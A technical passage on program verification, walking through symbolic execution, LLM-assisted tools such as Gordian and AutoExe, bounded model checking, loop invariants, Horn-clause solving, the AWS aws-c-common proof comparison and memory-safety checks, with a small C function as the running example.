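If a program calls `strip` on three different two-character texts, an engine that follows each call into the function has 4³ = 64 combinations of paths to explore. A function summary avoids this repetition. The engine analyses `strip` once, merges all its paths at the exit, and describes the result in terms of the inputs: 2 if neither character is a space, 1 if exactly one is, and 0 if both are. It then inserts this description at each call.

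Kuznetsov and colleagues doubt that function summaries save much work, because the conditions inside the function reappear in the summary and make later queries harder. For an engine like KLEE, they argue, using an exact summary takes about as much work as analysing the function again, except that it avoids the checks on inner paths that no input can follow. Summaries help more in tools like DART, which run the whole program again for every new path. Godefroid proposed them for such tools, and a later version adds to a summary one path at a time and uses it whenever the inputs of a new call match a path it already contains.

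A loop summary does the same for all iterations of a loop. It works well if every variable changes by a fixed amount in each iteration. In `strip`, `i` equals k after k iterations, so a single formula with an unknown k covers any number of them. The value of `j` also depends on the characters, so knowing k only narrows `j` to between 0 and k.

Such a loose summary can cause a false alarm. Suppose the harness allows only nine-character texts that contain at least one space. The function then keeps at most eight characters and never overflows. But the summary has discarded the link between `j` and the characters, so it allows `j` to be 8 when the ninth character arrives, and the tool reports an error that can't happen. For this reason, path-by-path tools rarely use loop invariants, although a loose summary can't produce a wrong pass if it includes every real run.

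### Starting in the middle and skipping code

Under-constrained execution, which Engler and Dunbar described in 2007, starts directly at a chosen function, with unknown arguments. To check `strip` inside a large program, the engine would normally have to reach the call first, and 30 independent branches on the way would create a billion paths. An under-constrained run skips that code and starts at `strip`. The pointer `in` then has no known target, so the engine has to create an object for it to point to when `strip` first reads from it.

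The engine no longer accounts for what the rest of the program guarantees. If every caller of `strip` passes at most eight characters, the overflow can't occur, but the engine still reports it. Someone has to rule out the case by hand or add a condition on `n`. The same decision arises when a language model writes the harness. A pass is more valuable than an alarm, because it covers more inputs than the program ever supplies. But that holds only if the made-up objects include every arrangement of memory that a real caller could pass, such as two pointers to the same array.

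Chopped execution starts at the beginning of the program but skips calls that the user judges irrelevant. If `strip` called a logging function with ten independent branches, the call would multiply the number of paths by 1,024, and skipping it would avoid that. The logging function might change memory that later code reads, so the engine saves the state at the skipped call and works out which memory the call could modify. If the program later reads from that memory, the engine runs the skipped function from the saved state and applies its effects to the current state.

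Skipping code saves less if the program often needs the skipped results. The engine also misses errors inside the logging function unless it has to run that function after all, so the user is also relying on the choice of what to skip.

### Gordian: a model writes code to help the solver

Language models offer another way around code that symbolic execution handles badly. Gordian, the tool in Bouras and Mechtaev's *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026), keeps KLEE and its solver and uses a language model only at specific points. It first runs KLEE with very short solver timeouts to find branches that KLEE fails to reach. It then gives the model the code around such a branch. The model writes one of three forms of ghost code, which is extra code that helps the analysis but isn't part of the real program.

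The first form runs a difficult calculation backwards. In one example, a function computes (a² + 6) mod 97, and the program checks that a is above 20 whenever the result is 42. Gordian replaces the calculation with a new unknown, and the solver finds that the unknown must be 42. The model's ghost code then tries the numbers from 0 to 96 and finds that 6 and 91 give 42. Only 6 fails the check, so it is a counterexample.

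An approximate inverse can be enough. In another example, the program computes the sine and cosine of x and takes a branch if x is at least 2 and their product is negative. The solver can't handle trigonometry, so it returns 10 for the sine and −1 for the cosine. No angle has a sine of 10, so the ghost code returns the closest match, about 1.67. Gordian moves this to the nearest allowed value, 2.0, and computes the real sine and cosine, about 0.909 and −0.416. Their product is negative, so x = 2.0 reaches the branch.

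The second form is a simpler stand-in for code that the solver can't handle, such as a call to an outside library. A stand-in for the `sha256` function in the previous section could let the solver produce some x, but the real hash of that x would almost certainly be wrong. Gordian would detect this because it runs every input on the original program.

The third form deals directly with path explosion. Data structures built from pointers can have a huge number of shapes, so the model writes code that sets up a few typical shapes and leaves the stored values unknown. For a function that checks whether linked records form a ring, KLEE did not reach the code behind the check in ten minutes, while Gordian covered every branch in two seconds using five shapes from the model.

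Bouras and Mechtaev compared Gordian with three configurations of KLEE and with ConcoLLMic, a tool that replaces the solver with a language model. Each tool had 36 hours per configuration. The comparison used 53 small programs, each with a hard-to-reach branch called a logic bomb, the mathematical library FDLibM, and source files from four programs that process structured text. The language models were GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-Chat 3.2. The table shows each tool's best result.

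| Test | KLEE | ConcoLLMic | Gordian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic bombs triggered, of 53 | 21 | 35 | 50 |
| Lines covered in FDLibM | 70.2% | 31.1% | 90.2% |
| Lines covered in the four text-processing programs | 26.1% | 8.4% | 56.1% |

ConcoLLMic beat KLEE on the small programs but fell far behind on the larger ones, partly because it could not prepare some files for analysis. Cottontail, another tool that uses a language model, reached 32.2% coverage on the text-processing programs. Gordian also used 91–96% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models process) than these two tools on average. The comparison measured only coverage, so it doesn't show how many additional bugs Gordian would find.

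The ghost code is often wrong. In a sample of 100 attempts to run code backwards, 45 led to the intended path, 37 failed because the ghost code didn't run, didn't fit the tool or computed the wrong thing, and 18 failed because the search found no consistent input. These failures waste time but don't create false alarms, since Gordian replays each input on the original program. Gordian can still miss paths, because a suitable input may exist even when the search fails, and if the model omits a shape, the engine never explores the paths that need it.

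### AutoExe: a model in place of the solver

*Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution* (Li, Meng and Duck, 2025) keeps the division into paths but replaces the solver with a language model. Its tool, AutoExe, splits a program into groups of paths that visit the same statements. For each group, it removes the code that those paths never reach or that doesn't affect the property, then asks the model whether the property always holds for the remaining code.

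The number of groups is finite even when the number of paths is infinite. `strip` has three groups, whatever the length of the text: no characters, only spaces, and at least one character to keep. This solves path explosion in theory, but the third group contains nearly the whole function, so the model still has to work out that `j` can reach 8. The method also accepts properties in plain English and code in several languages, because the model reads the code directly and AutoExe doesn't need to translate it into formulas.

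Li and colleagues compared how often seven open models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, answered correctly when given split programs and when given whole ones. On 85 Python programs, splitting raised average accuracy from 86.4% to 91.1%. On 31 harder programs in Python and C, it raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 72.4%. The small Llama 3.1 8B gained the most on the first set, from 83.5% to 98.8%, but Gemma 3 27B did worse with split programs on both sets.

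In one case, splitting a Python function into parts helped GPT-4o mini check it. The function rounds a number to the nearest integer, and the property to check is that rounding never increases the number's absolute value. This fails for 2.5, which the function rounds to 3. GPT-4o mini replied that the property always holds when it was given the whole function, but answered correctly when it was given only the part for positive numbers ending in .5, which is 84% shorter. CrossHair, a conventional symbolic execution tool for Python, found no violation.

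In a larger test, Li and colleagues used five known bugs from programs for X11, a Unix window system, with about 244,000 lines of code. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, each found three of the five when given only AutoExe's extracts. They found one when given the complete functions and none when given the complete files. But the researchers had written each property by negating the condition of the known crash, so each property already specified which error to look for.

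A pass from AutoExe is a prediction, with no proof to check. At 72.4% accuracy, more than a quarter of its answers are wrong. Li and colleagues accept this and recommend the method as a complement to solvers, which they expect to remain better at some tasks, such as solving systems of linear equations.

### Models that imitate the engine

Feng and colleagues tried to replace the symbolic execution engine with GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on 80 of their 100 C programs, along with KLEE's output for them, then asked it to predict KLEE's output for the other 20. It matched KLEE on four of them, but a match meant only that it produced the right number of files, one per path, even if their contents were wrong. It also identified the path with the most conditions in four programs.

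The failures were largest where path explosion was worst. The model produced output for 12 paths in the program with 1,002, and for 21 in the one with 180. It also made up paths, giving 27 for a program that had three. Three of its four matches were on programs with at most five paths, which KLEE handles easily without help.

In *Can Large Language Models Solve Path Constraints in Symbolic Execution?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models the narrower task of finding an input that exactly follows a given complete path through a Python program. The 509 paths came from solutions to programming exercises and passed through an average of 103 branch statements. Nine models answered without a separate reasoning stage: GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, DeepSeek-V3, two sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and Qwen3-coder. The other five were the reasoning models o3-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1,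 GPT-oss and Qwen3-thinking.

The best model, o4-mini, found a correct input for 65.6% of the paths, with Qwen3-thinking and DeepSeek-R1 close behind. The best model without a reasoning stage, GPT-4.1, reached 46.8%, and Gemma 3 12B reached 11.0%. Accuracy fell on long paths and was mostly below 40% on those with more than 50 branch conditions. Wang and colleagues also read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts and found that the most common cause, in 12 of them, was a mistake about what a Python library function does.

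A second test covered the other half of the solver's job, recognising paths that no input can follow. Models had to classify 2,010 paths as possible without an error, impossible, or leading to a division by zero. Qwen3-235B had the highest accuracy, 82.9%, but always answering "division by zero" would have scored 72%. Qwen3-235B recognised only 6.6% of the impossible paths. DeepSeek-R1 recognised 96.5% of them, but it also labelled so many other paths impossible that it identified only 26.6% of the paths leading to a division by zero.

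This second kind of mistake is more dangerous than a wrong input, because the engine drops a path wrongly labeled impossible without trying any input, and the mistake goes unnoticed. Running the program on a wrong input shows immediately that it takes a different path. An engine that relied on DeepSeek-R1's answers would have dropped most of the paths that lead to a division by zero, although the model still flagged at least one path in 77 of the 120 faulty programs.

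Nobody appears to have repeated either study with the strongest models of late 2026. The closest newer evidence is *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether 14 models could tell if a given property holds for a C program. The 500 tasks, half of them with a violation, came from a competition for verification tools. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, correctly judging 98.3% of the programs where the property held and 92.0% of those where it didn't. If it judged all 500 programs at these rates, about one in thirteen of the programs it passed would violate the property.

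Violations were harder to detect in longer programs. Among programs of 101 to 200 lines, Opus 4.7 detected 77.7% of the violations, and four of the 14 models missed more than half of all violations. Bayer and colleagues ran this comparison without a reasoning stage, which may understate what the models can do. They also raised the share of violations that the small model Qwen3-8B detected from 49.4% to 67.3% by training it further on 3,208 records of bugs found by Soteria, a symbolic execution engine, and having it reason before answering.

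### When a pass is still sound

A pass from symbolic execution is sound only if the paths the engine checked cover every real run that the assumptions allow. Wei and colleagues call an engine sound if it captures all real runs, and complete if every path it reports corresponds to a real run. Bouras and Mechtaev use "soundness" for a different guarantee, that Gordian's inputs reach the code it claims to cover. That guarantee makes Gordian's alarms trustworthy but doesn't support a pass. The table sorts the techniques by whether the paths they check cover every allowed run.

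| Technique | Is a pass sound? | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Search heuristics | Yes, if every path finishes | Time runs out first |
| Exact state merging and veritesting | Yes, if every path finishes, alone or merged | Harder solver queries |
| Exact function and loop summaries | Yes, if the summary covers every path | Harder solver queries |
| Approximate loop summaries | Yes, if the summary includes every real run | False alarms |
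| Under-constrained execution | Yes for the chosen function, if the made-up memory covers every real case | False alarms from inputs that no caller passes |
| Chopped execution | Only for the code that ran, if the engine recovers every effect that matters | Missed errors in skipped code |
| Gordian's ghost code | No | Missed paths, though alarms are real |
| Model-generated inputs for given paths | No | Missed paths, though a run exposes a wrong input |
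| AutoExe's verdicts | No | Wrong passes and false alarms |
| Model imitation of KLEE | No | Missing and invented paths |

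## Checking all paths: loop bounds and invariants

State merging and similar techniques reduce the work of searching a program's paths. Two other methods cover all the paths at once. Bounded model checking encodes every path, up to a fixed number of loop iterations, in a single formula. A loop invariant covers any number of iterations, but a person or a tool has to find it first.

### Unrolling `strip` to a bound

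Suppose the harness allows any text of 0 to 20 characters. With a loop bound of 2, a bounded model checker replaces the loop in `strip` with two copies of its body:

```c
if (i != n) {
    if (in[i] != ' ') out[j++] = in[i];
    i++;
    if (i != n) {
        if (in[i] != ' ') out[j++] = in[i];
        i++;
        /* the copies end here */
    }
}
```

This code has no loop, so the tool can translate it into a formula of fixed size, which a solver can decide given enough time. *Unbounded Software Model Checking with Incremental SAT-Solving* (2018) describes the bound as both what makes bounded model checking decidable and the source of its limitations.

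The bound needed to find a bug depends on the bug. In `strip`, `j` rises by at most one per round, so a write in the eighth round lands no further than position 7, the last one in `out`. With a bound of 8, the formula covers all 511 paths through texts of up to eight characters, and the tool finds nothing. Raising the bound to 9 adds the 512 paths through nine-character texts. On 511 of these, the text contains at least one space and the result fits. On the remaining path, all nine characters are non-spaces and the last write lands at position 8, past the end of `out`, so the solver returns such a text as a counterexample.

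Some studies of LLM-written programs have used a bound of 10, which is enough to find this overflow. It would miss the same mistake with a 16-character buffer, which takes 17 rounds to overflow. A tool can instead raise the bound step by step, so that the user doesn't have to guess it. *Verifying components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) lists this incremental mode as one of ESBMC's options. The incremental mode would stop with a counterexample for `strip` at a bound of 9, but it would never stop on a correct program whose loop has no upper limit.

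Besides limits on loops, a program may need limits on the depth of recursion, the size of data structures and its access to other functions, according to *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025), a study of memory-safety proofs.

### Unwinding assertions

Some runs have not finished when the copies of the loop body run out. The tool can add the assumption `i == n` at that point, which discards every run that would continue. Alternatively, it can add `i == n` as an assertion and report a failure if any run violates it. This is an unwinding assertion. The choice changes what a pass on the original `strip` means:

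| Lengths the harness allows | Loop bound | Unwinding assertion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 8 | off | pass, but only for texts of up to 8 characters |
| 0 to 20 | 8 | on | failure, because the bound is too low |
| 0 to 20 | 9 | off | overflow found |
| 0 to 8 | 8 | on | pass for every text the harness allows |

A failed unwinding assertion means that some allowed text needs a ninth round, not that `strip` has a bug. The user has to raise the bound or restrict the harness. Without the assertion, the tool reports a pass even though it hasn't checked any longer texts, including those that overflow.

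Programmers who write such proofs mostly use low bounds. In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) examined 2,005 proofs from 24 open-source projects, written for CBMC or for Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust that builds on CBMC. Explicit loop bounds appeared in 54% of the proofs. Among these, the median highest bound was 2 and the maximum was 1,515. All 24 projects used unwinding assertions, and only two proofs failed because of them.

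Where a proof passed with unwinding assertions on, every run that the harness allowed finished within the bound, so the low bounds don't mean that these tools silently skipped longer runs. But the harness may allow only a narrow range of inputs. A harness that gives `strip` only two characters passes with a bound of 2 and the unwinding assertion on, even though the code still has the overflow.

### k-induction

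To prove anything about texts of every length, `strip` first needs a repair:

```c
if (in[i] != ' ' && j != 8)
    out[j++] = in[i];
```

The function now keeps the first eight non-space characters and ignores the rest. A path-by-path tool still forks on every character, even after `out` is full, so a text of length n has 2^n paths. A bounded model checker can verify the repaired function for texts of up to 20 or 200 characters, but not for all lengths.

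In 2000, Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck described k-induction, a way to extend a bounded check to runs of any length. The base case checks that the property holds in the first k rounds. The induction step starts from an arbitrary state, whether or not a real run can reach it, and checks that any k consecutive rounds without a violation are followed by another round without one. If both checks succeed, the property holds in every round.

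A loop starts with a = 0 and b = 1 and swaps them in every round. The property is that a is never 5 at the start of a round. With k = 1, the induction step fails, because the state a = 0, b = 5 satisfies the property but the swap makes a equal to 5 at the start of the next round. With k = 2, the step succeeds, because a takes both values over two consecutive rounds. If the property holds in both rounds, neither value is 5, so a can't be 5 in the next round.

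For the repaired `strip`, the property is that every write lands at a position from 0 to 7. The base case succeeds for any k, but the induction step fails. It may start from `j` = 9 and read k spaces, which cause no writes and so no violation. If a letter follows, the function writes it to position 9 because `j` is not 8. No real run reaches `j` = 9, but the induction step doesn't exclude it. Raising k doesn't help, because the solver can add more spaces. The proof needs an extra fact that rules out `j` = 9.

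Dantas and colleagues list ESBMC, CPAchecker and 2LS as tools that offer k-induction, and CBMC and SeaHorn as tools that don't.

### An invariant for the repaired function

The missing fact is 0 ≤ `j` ≤ 8 at the start of every round. It holds on entry to the loop, where `j` is 0. To show that every round preserves it, assume that it holds at the start of some round and consider what the round can do:

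- If the character is a space, `j` stays the same.
- If the character is not a space and `j` is 8, `j` also stays the same.
- If the character is not a space and `j` is not 8, then `j` is between 0 and 7. The write lands inside `out`, and `j` rises to a value between 1 and 8.

The statement is therefore a loop invariant, and it proves that every write to `out` is safe for every n. The argument has one case for the start and three for each pass through the loop, regardless of the number of paths. A solver can check each case with a short query. For the write, it searches for a `j` that satisfies 0 ≤ `j` ≤ 8 and `j` ≠ 8 but lies outside 0 to 7, and finds none. The proof covers only writes to `out`. Reading `in[i]` is safe only if the caller supplies n characters.

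A statement can be true in every round and still be useless for such a proof. Beyer, in *Safeguarding AI-Based Software Development and Verification using Witnesses*, separates three requirements: the statement must hold at the start of every round, it must be inductive (if it holds at the start of one round, it holds at the start of the next), and it must be safe, meaning that it implies the property. For the repaired `strip`:

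| Statement | True in every round | Inductive | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| `j` ≤ 100 | yes | no, since a round could raise `j` from 100 to 101 | no |
| `j` ≥ 0, ignoring integer overflow | yes | yes | no, since it allows a write at position 9 |
| 0 ≤ `j` ≤ 8 | yes | yes | yes |

Beyer's example is a loop that sums at most 255 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The property is that the sum s never exceeds 65,025 (255 × 255). This limit alone is not inductive, because another iteration could add to a sum that has already reached it. The invariant has to relate s to the number of iterations i, with s ≤ 255i and i ≤ 255.

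An invariant takes insight to find but is routine to check. Beyer points out that an invariant's source doesn't matter if an independent tool checks it, so a language model can propose invariants and no one has to trust the model.

People were proving programs correct through statements attached to points in the code before symbolic execution existed. Gurfinkel, Kahsai and Navas, in *Algorithmic Logic-Based Verification*, trace the idea to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing and to the logic that Floyd and Hoare developed in the late 1960s. Yet only three of the 24 projects that Kolyakov and colleagues studied contain written invariants. Two are cryptographic libraries and the third is a timekeeping library.

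### `strip` as Horn clauses

SeaHorn's default method searches for the invariant automatically, by solving constrained Horn clauses. For the repaired `strip`, the unknown relation Inv(i, j, n) stands for the combinations of values that may occur at the start of a round. If c is the next character, the rules are:

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | i = 0 and j = 0 | Inv(i, j, n) |
| Space | Inv(i, j, n), i ≠ n, c = space | Inv(i + 1, j, n) |
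| Full | Inv(i, j, n), i ≠ n, c ≠ space, j = 8 | Inv(i + 1, j, n) |
| Keep | Inv(i, j, n), i ≠ n, c ≠ space, j ≠ 8 | Inv(i + 1, j + 1, n) |
| Error | Inv(i, j, n), i ≠ n, c ≠ space, j ≠ 8, and j < 0 or j > 7 | false |

The solver has to find a definition of Inv that makes every rule true, and "0 ≤ j ≤ 8" works. With this definition, the entry, space, full and keep rules repeat the checks from the proof by hand, and the error rule is true because its "if" part can never hold.

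The original `strip` has no full rule, and its keep and error rules lack the condition j ≠ 8. The entry rule gives Inv(0, 0, 9), and eight uses of the keep rule give Inv(8, 8, 9). If the ninth character is also not a space, the error rule yields "false". No definition of Inv can avoid this, and the sequence of rules is the same counterexample that the bounded check finds.

### Searching for an invariant

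Spacer, SeaHorn's default solver, builds its invariants from bounded proofs. *SMT-based Model Checking for Recursive Programs* (Komuravelli, Gurfinkel and Chaki, 2014) describes the algorithm. The algorithm first looks for a violation within a bound. If there is none, it checks whether the facts behind that bounded proof also hold without the bound. If they do, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the algorithm raises the bound and starts again. The bound limits the depth of nested calls because the paper deals with recursive functions, which can also represent loops.

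Whether the proof succeeds depends on which facts the solver picks. Both "j ≤ 2" and "0 ≤ j ≤ 8" are enough to prove the writes safe for runs of up to two rounds of the repaired `strip`, but only "0 ≤ j ≤ 8" still holds after the third round and all later ones. The *Competition Report* (2021) of a yearly contest for Horn-clause solvers explains that when Spacer has ruled out one dangerous case, it generalises the proof into a lemma that rules out many. Without such lemmas, a search that excluded j = 9, then 10, then 11 would never end if integers were unlimited.

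The search can fail even on a very small program. Gurfinkel and colleagues give this example, in which `nondet()` is an arbitrary choice to continue or stop:

```c
int x = 1, y = 0;
while (nondet()) {
    x = x + y;
    y = y + 1;
}
assert(x >= y);
```

The assertion always holds if the integers don't wrap around. Spacer finds x ≥ y but not y ≥ 0, and it never terminates. The statement x ≥ y is not inductive by itself, because x = 1 and y = −1 satisfy it, but after two loop iterations x is 0 and y is 1. Real runs never have a negative y, and Spacer needs that fact to finish.

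IKOS, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, can supply it, and Spacer then proves the program almost at once. The combination also saves time on larger programs. For mnav, the autopilot software that SeaHorn proved free of buffer overflows, adding IKOS cut the total time from 764 seconds to 187 when SeaHorn first copied every function into its callers.

No improvement can make such a search succeed on every program. An algorithm that could always decide whether a program can reach an error could also decide whether any program P halts, by checking whether a run reaches a failing assertion placed after P. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide halting for all programs. Komuravelli and colleagues do guarantee that their algorithm eventually finds a counterexample if one exists, provided that the solver can decide the formulas involved, so in theory the search can run forever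 only on a program without a violation.

In practice, time and memory run out much sooner. Gurfinkel and colleagues tested SeaHorn on 215 competition tasks that an earlier version had not solved within a minute. With 30 minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory per task, Spacer proved 21 programs safe and found violations in 74, which left more than half undecided.

When the search fails, SeaHorn users can use the bounded mode. According to *DesCert* (2022), a report on software certification, that mode represents memory more precisely and is very effective at finding bugs. Another back end, the abstract interpreter Crab, finds invariants but can't produce counterexamples.

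### The aws-c-common proofs in three tools

The best comparison of KLEE, CBMC and SeaHorn on the same code uses aws-c-common, a C library of basic data structures used by other Amazon Web Services (AWS) software. AWS engineers had written about 170 unit proofs for it, each a harness that calls a single function and asserts what should be true afterward. According to *Unlocking the Power of Environment Assumptions for Unit Proofs* (2024), the work took three engineers 24 weeks.

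AWS wrote these proofs for CBMC, and Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting them to other tools (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021). They ported all 169 proofs to SeaHorn and 153 to KLEE. For KLEE, they left out proofs where the code contained inline assembly. They used SeaHorn's bounded engine, now called SeaBMC, because it works much like CBMC. The comparison therefore doesn't test Spacer's search for invariants.

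Adapting AWS's proofs took more than translating commands. The proofs left variables uninitialised. CBMC treats these as unknown values, but C doesn't define what they mean, so Priya and colleagues had to mark them as unknown explicitly. KLEE also works better if the harness fixes the size of each block of memory, because otherwise KLEE picks one size itself. The researchers had to restrict these sizes severely.

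The table shows average times per proof for four kinds of data structure, and the total for all of them:

| | Proofs | CBMC | SeaHorn | KLEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 18 | 58.9 s | 2.0 s | 0.7 s |
| Priority queue | 15 | 208.1 s | 10.6 s | 46.4 s |
| Ring buffer | 6 | 20.0 s | 29.5 s | 48.1 s |
| String | 15 | 6.3 s | 2.9 s | 139.7 s |
| Total for the whole library | 168 (KLEE: 153) | 6,475 s | 691 s | 8,577 s |

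SeaHorn was more than nine times as fast as CBMC overall, but its advantage varied widely. Priority queues accounted for almost half of CBMC's total time, and CBMC was faster than SeaHorn on ring buffers. KLEE was the fastest on linked lists and by far the slowest on strings. Priya and colleagues warn against using these times to rank the tools. The tools check the same written assertions but different built-in properties, the data structures differ in size, and the times for SeaHorn and KLEE exclude compilation.

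The way a proof is written also affects how fast it runs and which inputs it covers. The original proof for the function that returns the first element of a linked list builds a whole list in one loop and walks through it in another. The tool has to unroll both loops, and the result holds only up to the chosen length, although the function itself contains no loop. Priya and colleagues built just the first node and let its pointer to the next node hold an arbitrary, possibly invalid address. The tool would report a memory error if the function followed that pointer. It reports none, so the proof holds for lists of any length without a loop bound or an invariant.

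A year later, *Bounded Model Checking for LLVM* reported that SeaBMC and CBMC took about as long on the library as before, at 710 and 6,398 seconds. KLEE's total had fallen by a third, to 5,741 seconds. Two other verifiers, SMACK and Symbiotic, took 6,370 and 10,946 seconds.

SeaBMC has since been used on Rust, though the user still sets the loop bound. For *A Tale of Two Case Studies* (2025), Tafese, Gurfinkel and colleagues wrote 83 unit proofs for four Rust data-structure libraries and ran them in SeaBMC and Kani. SeaBMC was usually about ten times as fast, and with a 30-minute limit it timed out on one proof, while Kani timed out on five. The researchers couldn't attribute the difference to a single cause, but they found that compiler optimisations settle some assertions before the solver runs.

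They also checked parts of Winch, a compiler that turns WebAssembly programs into machine code, with 14 proofs covering about 3,300 lines. One counterexample showed them that Winch must run only on machines with 64-bit pointers, and they had to add this as an assumption before the proof could pass.

### Errors in code that had already passed

Priya and colleagues also looked for bugs that the original CBMC proofs had missed. Nearly all the bugs they found were in the proofs themselves, and several had been there for at least two years.

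One proof covered a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an overflow. Its final assertion tested whether the sum overflows, not the product. To keep CBMC's running time down, AWS had restricted the first number to either 0 or the largest possible value, and the wrong assertion holds for both. SeaHorn could handle every value, so the researchers removed the restriction and got a counterexample. If both numbers are 2⁴⁰, for example, the product overflows but the sum doesn't.

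Another error was in the definition of a valid byte buffer, which many proofs shared. The definition tested the buffer's current length instead of its capacity, so it accepted a buffer with a capacity above zero and no memory behind it. The proofs passed because their other assumptions guaranteed that the memory existed. The researchers found the error when they allowed memory allocation to fail, as it can in a real program. Their report led AWS to review all its CBMC proofs, which uncovered many more issues.

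In a proof about priority queues, some assertions could never fail because they were checked only under a condition that no input could satisfy. The condition used "and" instead of "or". SeaHorn found these assertions by testing whether any run could reach each one. CBMC's coverage report had already listed the unreachable line as never executed, but apparently nobody had noticed.

A proof about hash tables used a simplified stand-in for the function that deletes an entry, but the stand-in didn't reduce the count of entries. When the researchers put the real function back, the count could become negative because the harness allowed tables that contained more entries than their count. The faulty stand-in had hidden this.

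Priya and colleagues say they found no new bugs in the library, but their appendix describes one fault in its code. A function that checks whether a block of memory contains only zeros reads the block as 64-bit numbers, even if the program wrote it as another type. C's rules forbid this, so a compiler may reorder the reads and writes, and the function can return the wrong answer. They didn't know whether this happens in production. CBMC had never analysed the function, because the library substitutes a different version whenever CBMC runs.

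## Memory safety as a property to check

The AWS engineers had to specify what each function in aws-c-common should do, and they got some of it wrong, but CBMC adds the checks for memory errors automatically. The same checks apply to any C program, including one that a language model has written from a vague prompt. *CNnotator* (Byrnes and Dodds, 2026) cites a 2020 Google estimate that memory-safety errors cause 70% of the security bugs in Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser.

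### Spatial and temporal errors

*AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre et al., 2026) gives three conditions for a valid memory access. The access must refer to memory that the program has properly allocated, stay within the bounds of the target object, and happen during that object's lifetime. An access outside the bounds is a spatial error, and one outside the lifetime is a temporal error.

| Error | Example in C | What goes wrong |
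|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access (spatial) | `char a[8]; a[8] = 'x';` | The last position is 7 |
| Use after free (temporal) | `free(p); *p = 'x';` | The object no longer exists |
| Double free (temporal) | `free(p); free(p);` | The second call releases memory the program has already given back |
| Null dereference | `p = NULL; *p = 'x';` | The pointer refers to no object |

A null dereference usually crashes the program at once. The other three can go unnoticed and corrupt data that the program uses much later.

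A memory leak, where a program never frees memory it has stopped using, falls outside this definition because it involves no invalid access. Kolyakov and colleagues put leaks in a separate category, resource management, and found that only two of their 12 CBMC projects check for them. Other researchers count leaks as memory-safety errors, so a user has to find out which checks a tool ran before relying on a passing result.

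Reading uninitialised memory is a borderline case. Mathur, Murali and colleagues (2019), in *Deciding Memory Safety for Single-Pass Heap-Manipulating Programs*, include it among the usual memory-safety errors. But if `strip` keeps three characters and its caller reads `out[5]`, the read falls inside a live object and meets all three conditions, although it returns an unpredictable value. This is dangerous if the program uses that value as a pointer or an array index, because the next access could land anywhere.

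### From the definition to a solver query

A tool turns the definition into checks by adding an assertion before every access that might go wrong. For the write in `strip`, the result is equivalent to this:

```c
if (in[i] != ' ') {
    assert(0 <= j && j < 8);
    out[j++] = in[i];
}
```

According to *CBMC*, the checker uses a rough static analysis to decide where to add these assertions. Each assertion therefore marks only a possible bug, which the solver has to confirm or rule out.

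KLEE treats the check as one more branch. If the access can fail, KLEE saves a test that triggers the failure, then continues with the inputs for which the access is valid. In `strip`, `j` is an ordinary number on each path, so only one side of this branch is possible. In the loop without an `if` from the section on path explosion, `j` is a formula. In the ninth round of that loop, KLEE would report the overflow and continue with the texts that have a space among their first eight characters.

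When a program uses pointers, the tool must also determine which object each pointer refers to. KLEE keeps track of all memory objects and checks that the pointer's address lies inside a valid one. It gives each object its own array, so that the solver can ignore objects a query doesn't mention. Cadar and colleagues report that their solver could almost never handle the formulas produced by the simplest model, which treats memory as one long array of bytes. Because each object has its own array, KLEE clones a state when a pointer could refer to several objects. The address check misses a stray pointer that lands inside a different live object.

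Bounded model checkers avoid this gap by storing more than an address for each pointer. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* represents a pointer as a pair consisting of the object it points to and a position within that object. The checker can then test whether the pointer still refers to the correct object, and whether it is null or invalid. *Continuous Verification of Large Embedded Software using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking* (2009) explains that ESBMC catches temporal errors by adding a bit to each dynamically allocated object to record whether the object is still allocated.

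SeaBMC, SeaHorn's bounded engine, uses "fat pointers", which carry the object's base address, the current offset and the object's size. According to *Bounded Model Checking for LLVM*, an access B bytes past pointer p is valid if

0 ≤ p.offset + B < p.size.

If a program allocates one byte and writes to `*(p+8)`, the bounds condition becomes 0 ≤ 8 < 1, which is false. SeaBMC settles many of these checks by static analysis before the solver runs. To detect temporal errors, it keeps "shadow memory", extra data about each allocation that the program can't access. Calling `free(p)` sets an entry there to false, and SeaBMC checks that entry at every later access through `p`.

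For `strip` with `n` = 9, the object `out` has size 8 and the offset of each write is the current value of `j`. Let c₀ to c₈ be the nine characters and 32 the code for a space. As before, the brackets give 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The query for the ninth write is:

j₀ = 0

jₖ₊₁ = jₖ + [cₖ ≠ 32], for k = 0, 1, …, 7

c₈ ≠ 32

not (0 ≤ j₈ < 8)

The first two lines describe the eight earlier rounds, the third requires the program to reach the write, and the last negates the bounds check. The only solutions are again texts of nine non-space characters. The repaired function adds the condition j₈ ≠ 8, which leaves the query with no solution.

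These checks treat a whole allocation as one object. If `strip` wrote nine characters through a pointer to an eight-character field inside a larger record, the ninth would overwrite the next field but stay within the record. CBMC doesn't report such overflows, which caused Amusuo and colleagues to miss two known vulnerabilities in one set of runs and four in another.

### Cheap to state, not always cheap to prove

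Researchers often describe memory safety as a tractable property, for good reasons. The specification comes with the language, so users don't have to write it. Kolyakov and colleagues found that projects leave nearly all of a tool's default checks switched on (96.9% for CBMC and 100% for Kani) but use far fewer of the optional ones (52.8% and 0%, respectively). Default checks also avoid one source of mistakes. The same study found errors in the hand-written properties or conditions of 35 harnesses.

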